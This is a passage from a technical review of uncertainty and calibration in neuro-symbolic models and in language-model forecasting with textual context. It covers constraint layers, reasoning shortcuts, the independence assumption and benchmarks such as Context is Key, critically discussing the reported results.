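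Other studies provide only indirect evidence. A figure in Gogoi and colleagues' paper is labelled "uncertainty calibration", but it shows only a single line whose stated uncertainty grows with its error. Monninger and colleagues found that their sampled maps varied 31% more in hidden areas than in visible ones, which is the right direction, but they describe these values as qualitative indicators. The work on drivable-area priors measured ECE and NLL, but with the dataset's own map. Conformalised semantic maps, discussed in a later section, address coverage directly.

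The usual training and test scenes in nuScenes overlap in location, so a network may be tested on streets it was trained on, and its results may not carry over to unfamiliar places. MapTR's mean average precision is 45% with this split in Gu and colleagues' study, but 22% in Monninger and colleagues' study, which uses separate locations for training and testing. If the stated spreads do not grow with these errors, the map will be overconfident in new places, and any predictor trained to rely on it may be too.

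## Constraints and logical rules on a model's outputs

The predictors in the previous section take a map and its uncertainty as input. Designers can also treat a piece of knowledge as certain and use it to rule out some of a model's predictions.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint gives forbidden outcomes a probability of zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. For a rule $K$,

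$$p(y \mid x, K) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ obeys } K\}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y' \text{ obeys } K\}}$$

Suppose a network predicts that a car approaching a junction has a 50% chance of turning left, a 30% chance of going straight and a 20% chance of turning right. The map shows that left turns are banned there, so the constraint changes the probabilities to 0%, 60% and 40%. The probabilities of going straight and turning right have both doubled, although there is no new evidence about which of the two the car will do.

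The log loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51 if the driver goes straight, but it is infinite if the driver turns left anyway. The average loss over any test set that includes this case is then infinite too. Projecting a track onto a road carries the same risk because it sets the cross-road variance to zero.

Rescaling can also be wrong even when every driver obeys the rule. The network learned its probabilities mostly at junctions where left turns are legal. Where they are banned, drivers who wanted to turn left have to go another way. If they all go straight, the right forecast is 80% and 20%. The rescaled forecast of 60% and 40% is correct only if those drivers split between the other two directions in the same ratio as everyone else.

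A soft constraint makes forbidden outcomes less likely without excluding them:

$$p(y \mid x, K) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(y)}$$

Here $v(y)$ is 1 if the outcome breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. In the example, $\lambda = 4.6$ gives a left turn a probability of 1%, which would be calibrated if 1% of drivers in such cases ignored the ban. The log loss is then 4.6 when a driver turns left. When a driver obeys, it is only 0.01 higher than under the hard constraint. Strong sensor evidence can still raise the probability of a left turn. If the car is already turning and the network gives a left turn 99%, the soft constraint reduces this to 50%, while the hard constraint reduces it to zero.

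A hard constraint makes more sense for a self-driving car's own path, because the car's software controls whether it turns left. Forecasts of other drivers need a soft constraint, with a strength based on how often people break the rule.

### Rules in the loss function or the final layer

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, applied rules during training. Their semantic loss is a penalty based on the probability that a network's outputs satisfy a logical rule. If the network gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to $n$ yes-or-no statements, the penalty is proportional to

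$$-\log \sum_{y \text{ obeys } K}\; \prod_{i:\, y_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, y_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

The sum covers every combination of answers that obeys the rule. If exactly one of two labels must be true, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy the rule half the time, for a penalty of 0.69. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, in either order, satisfy it 82% of the time, for a penalty of 0.20. Confidence therefore lowers the penalty whether or not the answer is right.

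Xu and colleagues applied the penalty to unlabelled images of handwritten digits, alongside only 100 labelled ones, and accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. They explain that the penalty pushes the network to classify unlabelled examples confidently, which improves the boundary between classes. The same pressure could make the network overconfident where that boundary is still wrong.

Semantic loss only encourages a network to follow the rule. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built the hard constraint into the network's final layer:

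$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, c_K(x, y)}{Z(x)}$$

where $q$ is a learned distribution, $c_K$ is 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ rescales the result. This is the earlier formula, but the network now trains with the rule in place. It can therefore learn from data where the diverted drivers go. It still cannot learn that some of them ignore the ban.

Computing $Z$ is the difficult part. One task was to find the route with the lowest total weight across a map from the video game Warcraft II, divided into 12 × 12 squares. Each square is either on the route or off it, so there are $2^{144}$ combinations, most of which do not form a path. Ahmed and colleagues converted the rule that the squares must form a path into a circuit of sums and products that reuses repeated calculations, which made an exact answer practical.

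| Method | Grid paths: correct | Grid paths: valid | Warcraft: correct | Warcraft: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 5.6% | 7.0% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Semantic loss | 28.5% | 75.2% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6% | 100% | 78.2% | 100% |

The design guarantees perfect validity, so the gain in correct paths is the more informative result. Ahmed and colleagues cite calibrated predictions as one reason for wanting a probabilistic layer, but these experiments measured only accuracy and validity. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) still treats such layers as representative of the state of the art, and derives their rules from written descriptions. *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2026) objects that existing constraint layers lack a principled way to quantify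 uncertainty.

### Output constraints for Bayesian networks

Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned constraints into a prior on a network's weights $\theta$:

$$p_K(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T} g\bigl(f_\theta(x_t) \mid x_t\bigr)$$

Here $p_0$ is the default Gaussian prior, and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are sample inputs to which the rule applies. The function $g$ is large when the network's output $f_\theta(x_t)$ satisfies the rule. The method resembles the function-space priors described earlier. The constraint is usually soft, but Yang and colleagues suggest making it hard by drawing networks from the posterior and discarding those that break the rule. In a small test with 100 sampled networks, this filtering rejected every network trained with the default prior but only 4% of those trained with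 the constrained prior.

In the main medical test, the network used intensive care records to predict whether doctors would treat a patient for low blood pressure. Two rules required treatment for certain combinations of test results that were rare in the training data, such as high lactate with low bicarbonate. The constrained prior reduced the violation rate from 78% to 14%. Test accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.6%, but the F1 score, which balances missed treatments against false alarms, rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

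Yang and colleagues measured violations on inputs sampled from the region covered by the rules, not on real patients. The result shows that the network followed the rules, but not that its probabilities were right for real patients in that region. The study's results tables do not report calibration error. Yang and colleagues warn that experts may specify a constraint wrongly, or even maliciously, and recommend making constraints public so that others can review them.

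Some constraints describe what should happen rather than what does. In another test, the network learned from the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. The default network rated 36% of African American defendants and 11% of others as high-risk. A fairness constraint changed these shares to 34% and 31%, and agreement with COMPAS fell from 84% to 71%. Yang and colleagues expected this fall because they consider the COMPAS scores biased, so calibration against those scores would be the wrong test of the constrained network.

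### Reasoning shortcuts

Many neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic, apply rules to intermediate concepts. A network might detect pedestrians, red lights and green lights in a dashcam image, and a rule then determines whether the car may go. Developers usually label only the final answer, because labelling every concept is expensive.

A network may satisfy a rule using the wrong concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light always gives the right answer, so training doesn't correct it. This error, called a reasoning shortcut, becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network with a rule that lets emergency vehicles pass red lights.

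Formally, let $\beta$ be the program that turns concepts $c$ into an answer. A shortcut is a relabelling $\alpha$ of the concepts that leaves every answer in the training data unchanged:

$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$$

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. More examples of the same kind do not rule out a shortcut, because it fits all of them as well as the correct concepts do.

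Marconato and colleagues tested three types of neuro-symbolic model on MNIST-Half, in which a network sees two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and is given only their sum as a label. The training data include only some pairs, chosen so that the sums identify the digit 0 but not the others. All three models were at least 90% accurate on the sums but only about 43% accurate on the digits. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02 or less for the sums and about 0.70 for the digits, which shows that a model can be well calibrated on its final answer even when the concepts behind it are wrong.

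### Making a model aware of the ambiguity

BEARS is a type of ensemble that does not try to find the right concepts. It tries to make the model uncertain about the ambiguous ones. It trains networks one after another and rewards each for disagreeing with the earlier ones about concepts. Network $t$ maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Bigr) + \gamma_2\, H\bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\bigr)$$

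The first term rewards correct answers, the second rewards disagreement between networks, and the third rewards uncertainty within each network. Suppose one network labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light", and another labels both "pedestrian". Averaging their predictions gives each concept a probability of 50%, while both networks still predict with certainty that the car must stop.

These were the expected calibration errors (ECEs) on MNIST-Half. The new pairs combine familiar digits in ways missing from the training data. DeepProbLog connects neural networks to probabilistic logic programs, and logic tensor networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

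| Model | Digits, familiar pairs | Digits, new pairs | Sums, familiar pairs | Sums, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| DeepProbLog, deep ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| DeepProbLog, BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Semantic loss, BEARS | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Logic tensor networks | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
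| Logic tensor networks, BEARS | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

An ordinary deep ensemble helped much less than BEARS, probably because nothing in its training makes the networks learn different shortcuts. BEARS slightly worsened calibration on the familiar sums in two of the three models. It also left a large digit ECE of 0.37. With an accuracy of about 43%, that implies an average confidence of about 80% if the whole gap is overconfidence.

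On BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept ECE from 0.84 to 0.58. The model's uncertainty can also guide labelling. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues asked for labels where the model was least sure of its concepts. Concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 labels with BEARS, but levelled off at about 75% without it, no better than choosing examples at random.

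### The independence problem

Many neuro-symbolic models predict each concept separately and treat the predictions as independent once the image is known. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, show that this can prevent a model from expressing uncertainty. Their example is a traffic light that may be red or green but never both. With independent probabilities $p(r)$ and $p(g)$, the chance of obeying the rule is

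$$1 - p(r)\,p(g)$$

This equals 1 only if $p(r)$ or $p(g)$ is zero. A model that obeys the rule completely must therefore be certain that the light is not red or certain that it is not green. It cannot give each colour 50%, because independence would then imply a 25% chance that both lights are on.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove more generally that an independent model satisfies a rule completely only if it is certain about enough concepts to guarantee the rule, whatever values the others take.

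Some ways of enforcing a rule avoid this problem. Suppose a model gives each light an independent probability of 90%, and a final layer removes the forbidden combination and rescales. The result is 47% for red alone, 47% for green alone and 5% for neither. The two colours are no longer independent after rescaling, so the model can come close to 50% for each.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the training data instead. They represented each light by a handwritten 0 or 1 and included examples that broke the rule, labelled as violations. Two independent networks then learned to recognise both lights almost perfectly. Without the violations, which the 2024 analysis had also left out, the networks always predicted that both lights were off.

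Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that this version of the problem has no shortcut, because a violation means both digits are 1, which effectively labels them. They tested a task that does have a shortcut, in which the network is trained only on whether two digits, each 0 or 1, differ. Swapping every 0 and 1 leaves the answers unchanged. All 20 independent models learned the task, but 11 learned the digits swapped, and the models were highly confident either way.

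An independent model cannot express this ambiguity without failing the task. If it gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1, the four combinations are equally likely, so it also gives the correct answer a probability of only 50%. A joint model, which assigns a probability to each combination, can split its probability between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

The loss function also matters. The team compared semantic loss with a uniform loss, which favours equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the answer. They also tested a sequential model, which predicts one digit and then predicts the other given the first.

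| Model and loss | Concept ECE, with shortcut | Concept ECE, no shortcut | Concept accuracy, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 0.55 | 0.002 | 99.9% |
| Joint, semantic loss | 0.45 | 0.30 | 69% |
| Joint, uniform loss | 0.07 | 0.01 | 76% |
| Sequential, semantic loss | 0.55 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Sequential, uniform loss | 0.10 | 0.15 | 89% |

The joint and sequential models allow dependence between concepts, but they were still badly calibrated with semantic loss. The uniform loss fixed most of this miscalibration but lost information when the answers did identify the digits. The results partly support both sides, since assuming independence does little harm when the training answers determine the concepts but otherwise prevents a model from representing its uncertainty accurately. Developers therefore need to know whether their training answers determine the concepts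 before choosing a model.

### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues proposed a model that keeps the computational advantages of independence without its main limitation. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps. At each step it treats the remaining concepts as independent of one another, but predicts them using those already revealed. In the two-digit task, it could draw the first digit at random and then choose a second digit that fits.

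Training rewards the model for reconstructing hidden concepts and for giving correct answers. It also rewards entropy, so that the model covers all the concepts that fit an answer. The experiments included two versions of this entropy term, a conditional one that counts only concepts that fit the known answer and an unconditional one that counts all concepts.

These were the results on MNIST-Half:

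| Model | Digit ECE, familiar pairs | Digit ECE, new pairs | Digit accuracy, new pairs | Sum accuracy, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.87 | 39% | 6% |
| DeepProbLog, BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 39% | 6% |
| Diffusion, unconditional entropy | 0.38 | 0.33 | 57% | 11% |
| Diffusion, conditional entropy | 0.05 | 0.11 | 62% | 28% |

The diffusion model was much better calibrated only with the conditional entropy term. That version needs the rule in a form that allows exact calculation, such as a circuit, which is not always practical. The new pairs are also a narrow test of unfamiliar inputs, because the digits themselves look like those in the training data.

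On the dashcam images, the unconditional version of the diffusion model had a concept ECE of 0.19, much better than DeepProbLog's 0.39 but slightly worse than the 0.16 for BEARS. The evidence that the diffusion model is better calibrated than BEARS therefore comes from the handwritten digits. The dashcam ECEs are far lower than those in the BEARS study for the same dataset, so the two studies probably calculated them differently.

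Unequal probabilities can also be a reasonable response to a shortcut. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the uniform distribution over indistinguishable concepts as the desired one, but further context may distinguish them. For example, if a designer knows that 70% of the digits are 0, the more common shape must be the 0, which rules out the swapped labels. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) similarly uses known relationships between concepts as a soft prior during training.

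### Uncertain probabilities in logical rules

The probabilities in a rule may themselves be uncertain, particularly when they are estimated from little data. *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) replaces each fixed probability with a second-order probability, in this case a beta distribution that describes how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is.

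Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two independent faults occurs. Based on limited records, the probability of one fault is given a Beta(2, 18) distribution, with a mean of 10%, and the probability of the other a Beta(2, 8) distribution, with a mean of 20%. The probability of an alarm then has a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With ten times as much evidence in the same proportions, the mean would still be 28%, but the standard deviation would be 4 points. A system that passed on only the means would report 28% in both cases.

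Evidential deep learning applies a similar idea to neural networks. The network estimates how much evidence supports each class, and its uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{W}{W + E}$$

where $E$ is the total evidence and $W$ is the weight of the prior. Beta(2, 18) corresponds to $W = 2$ and $E = 18$, so $u$ is 0.10. For Beta(2, 8), it is 0.20.

DAIS combined evidential networks, which interpret sensor data, with modified inference algorithms, which carry second-order probabilities through the rules. It reports that evidential networks detected out-of-distribution inputs in many applications, and that accuracy rose when the system deferred decisions on highly uncertain inputs. The tests used only simulated and academic data.

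Second-order probabilities do not by themselves solve the shortcut problem. A network trained on thousands of correct "stop" labels may have plenty of evidence for its answers, and therefore a low $u$, and still confuse pedestrians with red lights.

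## Context given to language models as text

A language model can use knowledge written in ordinary sentences, without anyone first translating it into formal logical rules. SHIFT used a language model to draft code for traffic rules, but a separate network made the predictions. In most of the studies below, a language model reads the context and makes the forecast itself.

Giving context as text makes it much easier to supply, since an operator can type that a cash machine will be closed next week. But no equation specifies how far that sentence should move the forecast, so researchers have to find out by comparing forecasts made with and without it.

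### The Context is Key benchmark

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Context is Key*, built a benchmark for this comparison. It has 71 tasks, which draw on 2,644 time series from seven fields, including traffic, energy and retail. Each task supplies some past values and a text, and asks for a probability distribution over future values. The researchers wrote the texts by hand and designed the tasks so that the numbers alone are not enough for a good forecast. They distinguish five kinds of context:

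- **Intemporal information** stays true over time. For example, a series shows solar power output, which falls to zero at night.
- **Historical information** describes a past that the supplied numbers do not cover, such as which month usually has the most fires.
- **Future information** describes coming events, such as two hours of maintenance on a road sensor.
- **Covariate information** concerns related quantities, such as a heatwave that coincides with high electricity demand.
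- **Causal information** concerns which quantities affect which others.

One group of tasks shows why causal information needs careful reading. In Montreal, field fires and trash fires tend to rise and fall together. According to the text, the mayor wants to eliminate field fires and will therefore have all trash piles sprayed with water every day. Wetting the trash does not stop fields from burning, so the forecast for field fires should hardly change.

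The main method, Direct Prompt, gives a language model the text, the past values and a list of future times, and asks for one value per time. It repeats this 25 times and uses the spread of the answers as the stated uncertainty. That spread depends partly on how randomly the model picks its words, a setting unrelated to the time series.

### Scoring a forecast for a closed cash machine

The benchmark's score, the region-of-interest CRPS (RCRPS), adapts the continuous ranked probability score to tasks in which the text matters only for part of the forecast:

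$$\mathrm{RCRPS} = \alpha\left[\frac{1}{2|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\mathrm{CRPS}_i + \frac{1}{2|J|}\sum_{i \in J}\mathrm{CRPS}_i + \beta\,\mathrm{CRPS}(v, 0)\right]$$

Here $I$ is the region of interest, the times the text is about, and $J$ contains all other times. Each set gets half the weight, however short it is. The quantity $v$ is positive when a forecast breaks a stated constraint, such as an upper limit, and $\beta$ is 10, so violations are penalized heavily. The factor $\alpha$ puts all tasks on a common scale.

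In one task, the series is the number of daily withdrawals from a cash machine in England, and the text says that the building will be closed for eight days. Suppose the machine normally has 20 withdrawals a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and none while the building is closed. Four forecasters all predict the other days correctly but differ in how much they trust the text. These are their expected scores, without $\alpha$ or any constraint penalty:

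| Probability given to the closure | Score if the building closes | Score if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 2.26 |
| 50% | 3.35 | 4.47 |
| 95% | 1.15 | 10.26 |
| 100% | 1.13 | 11.13 |

A forecaster who keeps a 5% doubt about the text scores almost as well as one with no doubt when the text is right, and 0.87 points better when it is wrong. The doubt therefore improves the average score if such notices are wrong more than 2.5% of the time.

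Context is Key cannot reward this caution, because its texts were designed to be relevant and correct. Williams and colleagues included only context that should not make forecasts worse on average, and where a text described a future event, they edited the future values to include it. Human reviewers found the text useful in 95% of their ratings. The best strategy on such tasks is to believe all of the text, so a high score is not evidence that a model would handle a false or outdated notice well.

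### Results with and without the text

The table shows average scores (lower is better) and the number of extreme failures among 355 test cases. An extreme failure is a score above 5, which roughly means the forecast missed by five times the range of the true values. The researchers counted each as exactly 5 in the averages. LLM Processes, an alternative to Direct Prompt, predicts one value at a time. Chronos is a forecasting network that uses only numbers.

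| Model and method | Score without text | Score with text | Extreme failures without text | Extreme failures with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Direct Prompt | 0.473 | 0.159 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, Direct Prompt | 0.441 | 0.274 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B, LLM Processes | 0.311 | 0.236 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Direct Prompt | 0.305 | 0.463 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, LLM Processes | 1.020 | 1.974 | 35 | 107 |
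| Chronos-Large | 0.326 | – | 1 | – |

Adding the text cut the largest model's score by two-thirds (lower is better). Without the text, that model did much worse than Chronos, so its advantage came from the text rather than any special skill with numbers. Several small models made worse forecasts when given the text, even though it was correct and relevant.

A few failures can greatly worsen a model's average score. GPT-4o had the best average rank in the main comparison, but a much worse average score than Llama 3.1 405B. In the unweighted results, GPT-4o scored 0.252 and the Llama model scored 0.165 (lower is better). Without its five extreme failures, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.18. In one of its failures, the text described the series through equations and used scientific notation.

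The effect also depends on the kind of context. Information about the future lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.376 to 0.121, but on tasks with causal information its score rose from 0.504 to 0.858. Llama 3.1 405B improved with all five kinds of context, by 81% on tasks with information about the future and by 32% on those with causal information.

Williams and colleagues also ran a small test with doubtful context. GPT-4o had to forecast unemployment in an American county, with or without the figures for a whole state:

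| State figures in the text | Score |
|---|---|
| Right state, correct label | 0.058 |
| Right state, labelled as another state | 0.056 |
| Another state, correct label | 0.197 |
| None | 0.263 |

GPT-4o relied on the right figures just as much when they were labelled as coming from elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the model tends to treat any information it receives as useful. A more favourable explanation is that the figures fitted the county's own history and GPT-4o noticed this. Five cases per version are too few to tell which explanation is right. In a related comparison, three models forecast worse when the text contained figures for two unrelated states as well as the right one.

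### What these scores leave open about calibration

Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) use the same benchmark in *Beyond Naïve Prompting* and say that, for CRPS, "lower values indicate better forecast calibration". This is only partly true because CRPS also measures sharpness. Text giving the times when a machine will be closed allows a much sharper forecast, which alone would lower the score. The averages therefore cannot show whether the text made the stated uncertainty more accurate.

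Researchers could also measure coverage, the share of true values that lie between the lowest and highest of the 25 sampled forecasts, without producing new forecasts. If the true values and the samples came from the same distribution, expected coverage would be 24/26, or about 92%. Comparing this figure with the observed coverage, separately for times inside and outside the region of interest, would show whether a model that relies on a text becomes overconfident about what the text implies.

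### Explaining context and applying it

A language model can fail to use a text because it misunderstands the text or because it understands but still produces the wrong numbers. Ashok and colleagues separated these cases by asking models to explain how the text should affect the forecast before making one. Three language models compared each explanation with a reference that people had checked, and their verdicts agreed with those of human judges on 92–93% of a sample. A forecast counted as improved if the text reduced the CRPS in the region of interest by at least half.

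The best models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a correct explanation and an improved forecast in 75% of tasks. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters mostly failed to explain the effect. Larger models usually explained it correctly but often failed to improve the forecast, which the team calls the "Execution Gap". A correct explanation is therefore poor evidence that the accompanying probabilities are right.

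The size of the gap is uncertain. An improvement of 45% counts as a failure under the main criterion, although the pattern also appeared with thresholds from 30% to 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on this test than some much smaller models, yet it had the lowest error of all when it forecast without explaining first. The test may partly measure how a model reacts to being asked to explain.

Ashok and colleagues attribute the gap to trouble applying context, not to weak numerical skills, because the frontier models forecast about as well as Chronos-Large when given no text. But continuing a weekly pattern is a different numerical task from multiplying the values for three particular hours by five, and a model could be good at only one.

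### Correcting a statistical forecast

The team also tried giving the language model a finished forecast from a statistical or numerical model and asking it to change only what the text requires. In the median version, the language model repeatedly corrects only the forecast's median, so the new spread comes from the language model. In the sample-wise version, it corrects each sampled future separately, so the original model's uncertainty can carry over wherever the text is irrelevant. The sample-wise version seems better for calibration if the original model is well calibrated, but the comparison used RCRPS and cannot confirm this.

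The scores below are averages over the benchmark. They are not comparable with those in the earlier study. For example, GPT-4o without text scored 0.441 there and 0.665 here. The last column shows the best of six combinations of correction method and original forecaster.

| Model | No text | Text | Text, correcting a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 0.167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.114 | 0.110 |
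| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.457 | 0.108 | 0.110 |
| GPT-4o | 0.665 | 0.317 | 0.184 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.344 |

Text reduced the errors of the three frontier models at the top of the table by 46–78%, but correction substantially helped only GPT-5.2. Newer models have since superseded all three.

The study's headline figure, a reduction in error of up to 50%, comes from the small Llama model in the last row. Most of that gain came from replacing a bad forecast with a reasonable one, rather than from understanding text. The replacement, from a numerical model called Lag-Llama, already scored 0.382 before the language model corrected it, and the corrections improved that score by only 10%.

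Correction beat direct forecasting for 13 of 17 models, but this count uses the best of six combinations for each model, chosen after seeing the results. With one fixed combination, sample-wise correction of Lag-Llama, correction helped 11 of the 17 models and made forecasts worse for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the same study, adding one solved example of the same type of task to the prompt reduced GPT-4o's error by 48% and GPT-5.2's and Gemini's by 4–7%, but did not reduce Claude's. In another experiment, a language model rated how difficult each task was, and the system sent the hardest 20% to Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen 2.5 0.5B both rated the tasks and forecast the rest, the average error fell from 0.592 to 0.316. Larger Qwen models picked less useful tasks to pass on, so a model's general ability did not predict how well it judged difficulty.

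### Training on text that should help

Direct prompting uses models that were not trained for forecasting. Training a model to combine text and numbers requires far more examples than people can write by hand. In *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that models trained on both often forecast no better than models that use only numbers. They suspect that the text in many datasets, such as news articles matched by date, adds little information. If so, the conditional mutual information between text and outcome, given the numbers, is close to zero, and even a perfect model could gain little from the text.

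They therefore showed a language model both the past and the future of a series and asked it for a plausible scenario that would help predict the change. This produced CAF-7M, a dataset with 7.4 million training examples. For the test set, GPT-5.2 forecast each series with and without the scenario, and they kept only the 904 examples where the scenario lowered the CRPS. Filtering the training set was too expensive, so it still includes scenarios that do not help.

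On the harder series, GPT-5.2 and other language models tended to forecast worse with the rejected scenarios than without them, even though each scenario was written with knowledge of the answer. Plausible text can evidently mislead even when its source is well informed. The filter also sometimes keeps a useless scenario that lowers the CRPS by chance, and it gives GPT-5.2 an advantage because GPT-5.2 selected the test set.

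To test the training data, the team built DoubleCast, which adds a text reader to Chronos. These are its results on the 904 test examples:

| Model | Text supplied | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| DoubleCast | Right scenario | 0.231 |
| DoubleCast | None | About 0.273 |
| DoubleCast | Scenario from another example | About 0.292 |
| Chronos | None | 0.278 |
| GPT-5.2, Direct Prompt | Right scenario | 0.217 |

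The two approximate figures come from published percentage changes. The change without text has a minus sign in the published table, but the hard and easy examples both show an increase, so the sign is presumably a misprint. DoubleCast clearly uses the text, and when given a scenario from a different series it does slightly worse than Chronos, which gets no text. It apparently does not detect the mismatch. The results include no coverage figures, so they do not show whether its forecasts became wider.

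On real text the gains were smaller. Without further training, DoubleCast had a CRPS 3–5% lower than Chronos on one real-world dataset and 1–2% lower on another. On a third it was 23–38% higher, probably because the forecasts there extended further ahead than any in DoubleCast's training data. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their generated texts are cleaner than those a working system would receive, and report that DoubleCast can get the timing of an event wrong, for example by spreading a two-day disruption over a longer period.

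### Finding the right text

In all of these tests, someone hands the model the relevant text. A working system would often have to search for it. Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Dr-CiK*, turned 279 forecasting tasks into search problems. They split the useful information for each task across several generated documents and added about 25 distractors per task, for a shared collection of 10,342 documents. There are five types of distractor:

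- documents about a different quantity
- documents about a different place or organisation
- documents about the wrong period
- documents that describe past events which the series does not show
- documents that are simply irrelevant

Some of these documents are hard to reject from the text alone. A report of a large drop in demand last March may name the right company and product, but the series shows no drop that month. The agent can only tell that the report is wrong by comparing it with the numbers.

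Most of the search agents recovered less than 5% of the useful information, and more than 70% of their citations pointed to distractors. Forecasts improved substantially when the researchers supplied the right information directly, but with the information the agents found, they often improved little and were sometimes worse than forecasts made without any text. The agents recovered nearly all the useful information when Tang and colleagues ran them on the original Context is Key texts, without the added distractors and fragmentation, so the difficulty lies in telling useful documents from similar ones.

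The documents are synthetic, and the ratio of distractors to useful documents is a design choice, so the 5% figure does not estimate how agents would perform on the open web. But the results show that the benefit measured with hand-picked context can disappear when a system has to choose its own context.

### Confidence in answers based on retrieved passages

Question answering with retrieved documents poses the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose a language model gives a 60% probability that the answer to a question is yes, and a search then finds a passage that supports yes. How far the probability should rise depends on how reliable such passages are. If searches find one for 80% of questions whose answer is yes and 20% of questions whose answer is no, the odds rise from 1.5 to 6, and the probability to 86%. In a collection full of distractors, those rates might be 55% and 45%, and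 the probability should rise only to 65%.

The passage may be worded identically in both collections, so the text alone is not enough to determine which probability is right. The model also needs information about how well the search works, just as the patrol-boat system needed the error rate of its zone labels.

If a second passage in the more reliable collection copies the first, the probability should stay at 86%. Treating the two as independent would raise it to 96%, the same double counting that affects trackers with a shared map. An irrelevant passage should leave the model's probability at 60%, and one that supports "no" should lower it to 27%.

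A calibration test should report results separately for correct, irrelevant and contradictory passages, because underconfidence with one kind and overconfidence with another could cancel out in a single expected calibration error (ECE).

### Language models as a source of priors

A language model can supply a prior for a conventional statistical model instead of making the forecast itself. The user asks the language model for a likely value and a range for some unknown quantity, and the statistical model combines these with data. Because the prior is explicit, an engineer can inspect or change it.

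Suppose a power company wants to know how much electricity demand rises for each extra degree on hot days. Ten days of data suggest 30 megawatts, with a standard error of 10. A language model suggests 20 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 5. Combining the two gives 22 megawatts with a stated error of 4.5. Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the language model usually is on such questions. Suppose its answers are typically off by 15 megawatts:

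| Prior | Stated error | Actual error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 MW | 10 MW | 95% |
| Standard deviation of 5 MW | 4.5 MW | 12.2 MW | 53% |
| Standard deviation of 15 MW | 8.3 MW | 8.3 MW | 95% |

The overconfident prior makes the estimate worse than one from the data alone, while more than halving the stated error. The wide prior, using the same suggestion of 20 megawatts, makes the estimate both more accurate and sharper. A language model that is often wrong can therefore still be useful if the prior is wide enough. As with other priors, the choice would hardly matter with a hundred times as much data.

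Researchers can judge how wide a language model's ranges should be by asking it about quantities similar to the one in question that have already been measured, and counting how often its ranges contain the known values. Asking the same question many times does not show this, because the model may give matching answers by repeating the same mistake, as the networks in an ensemble can.

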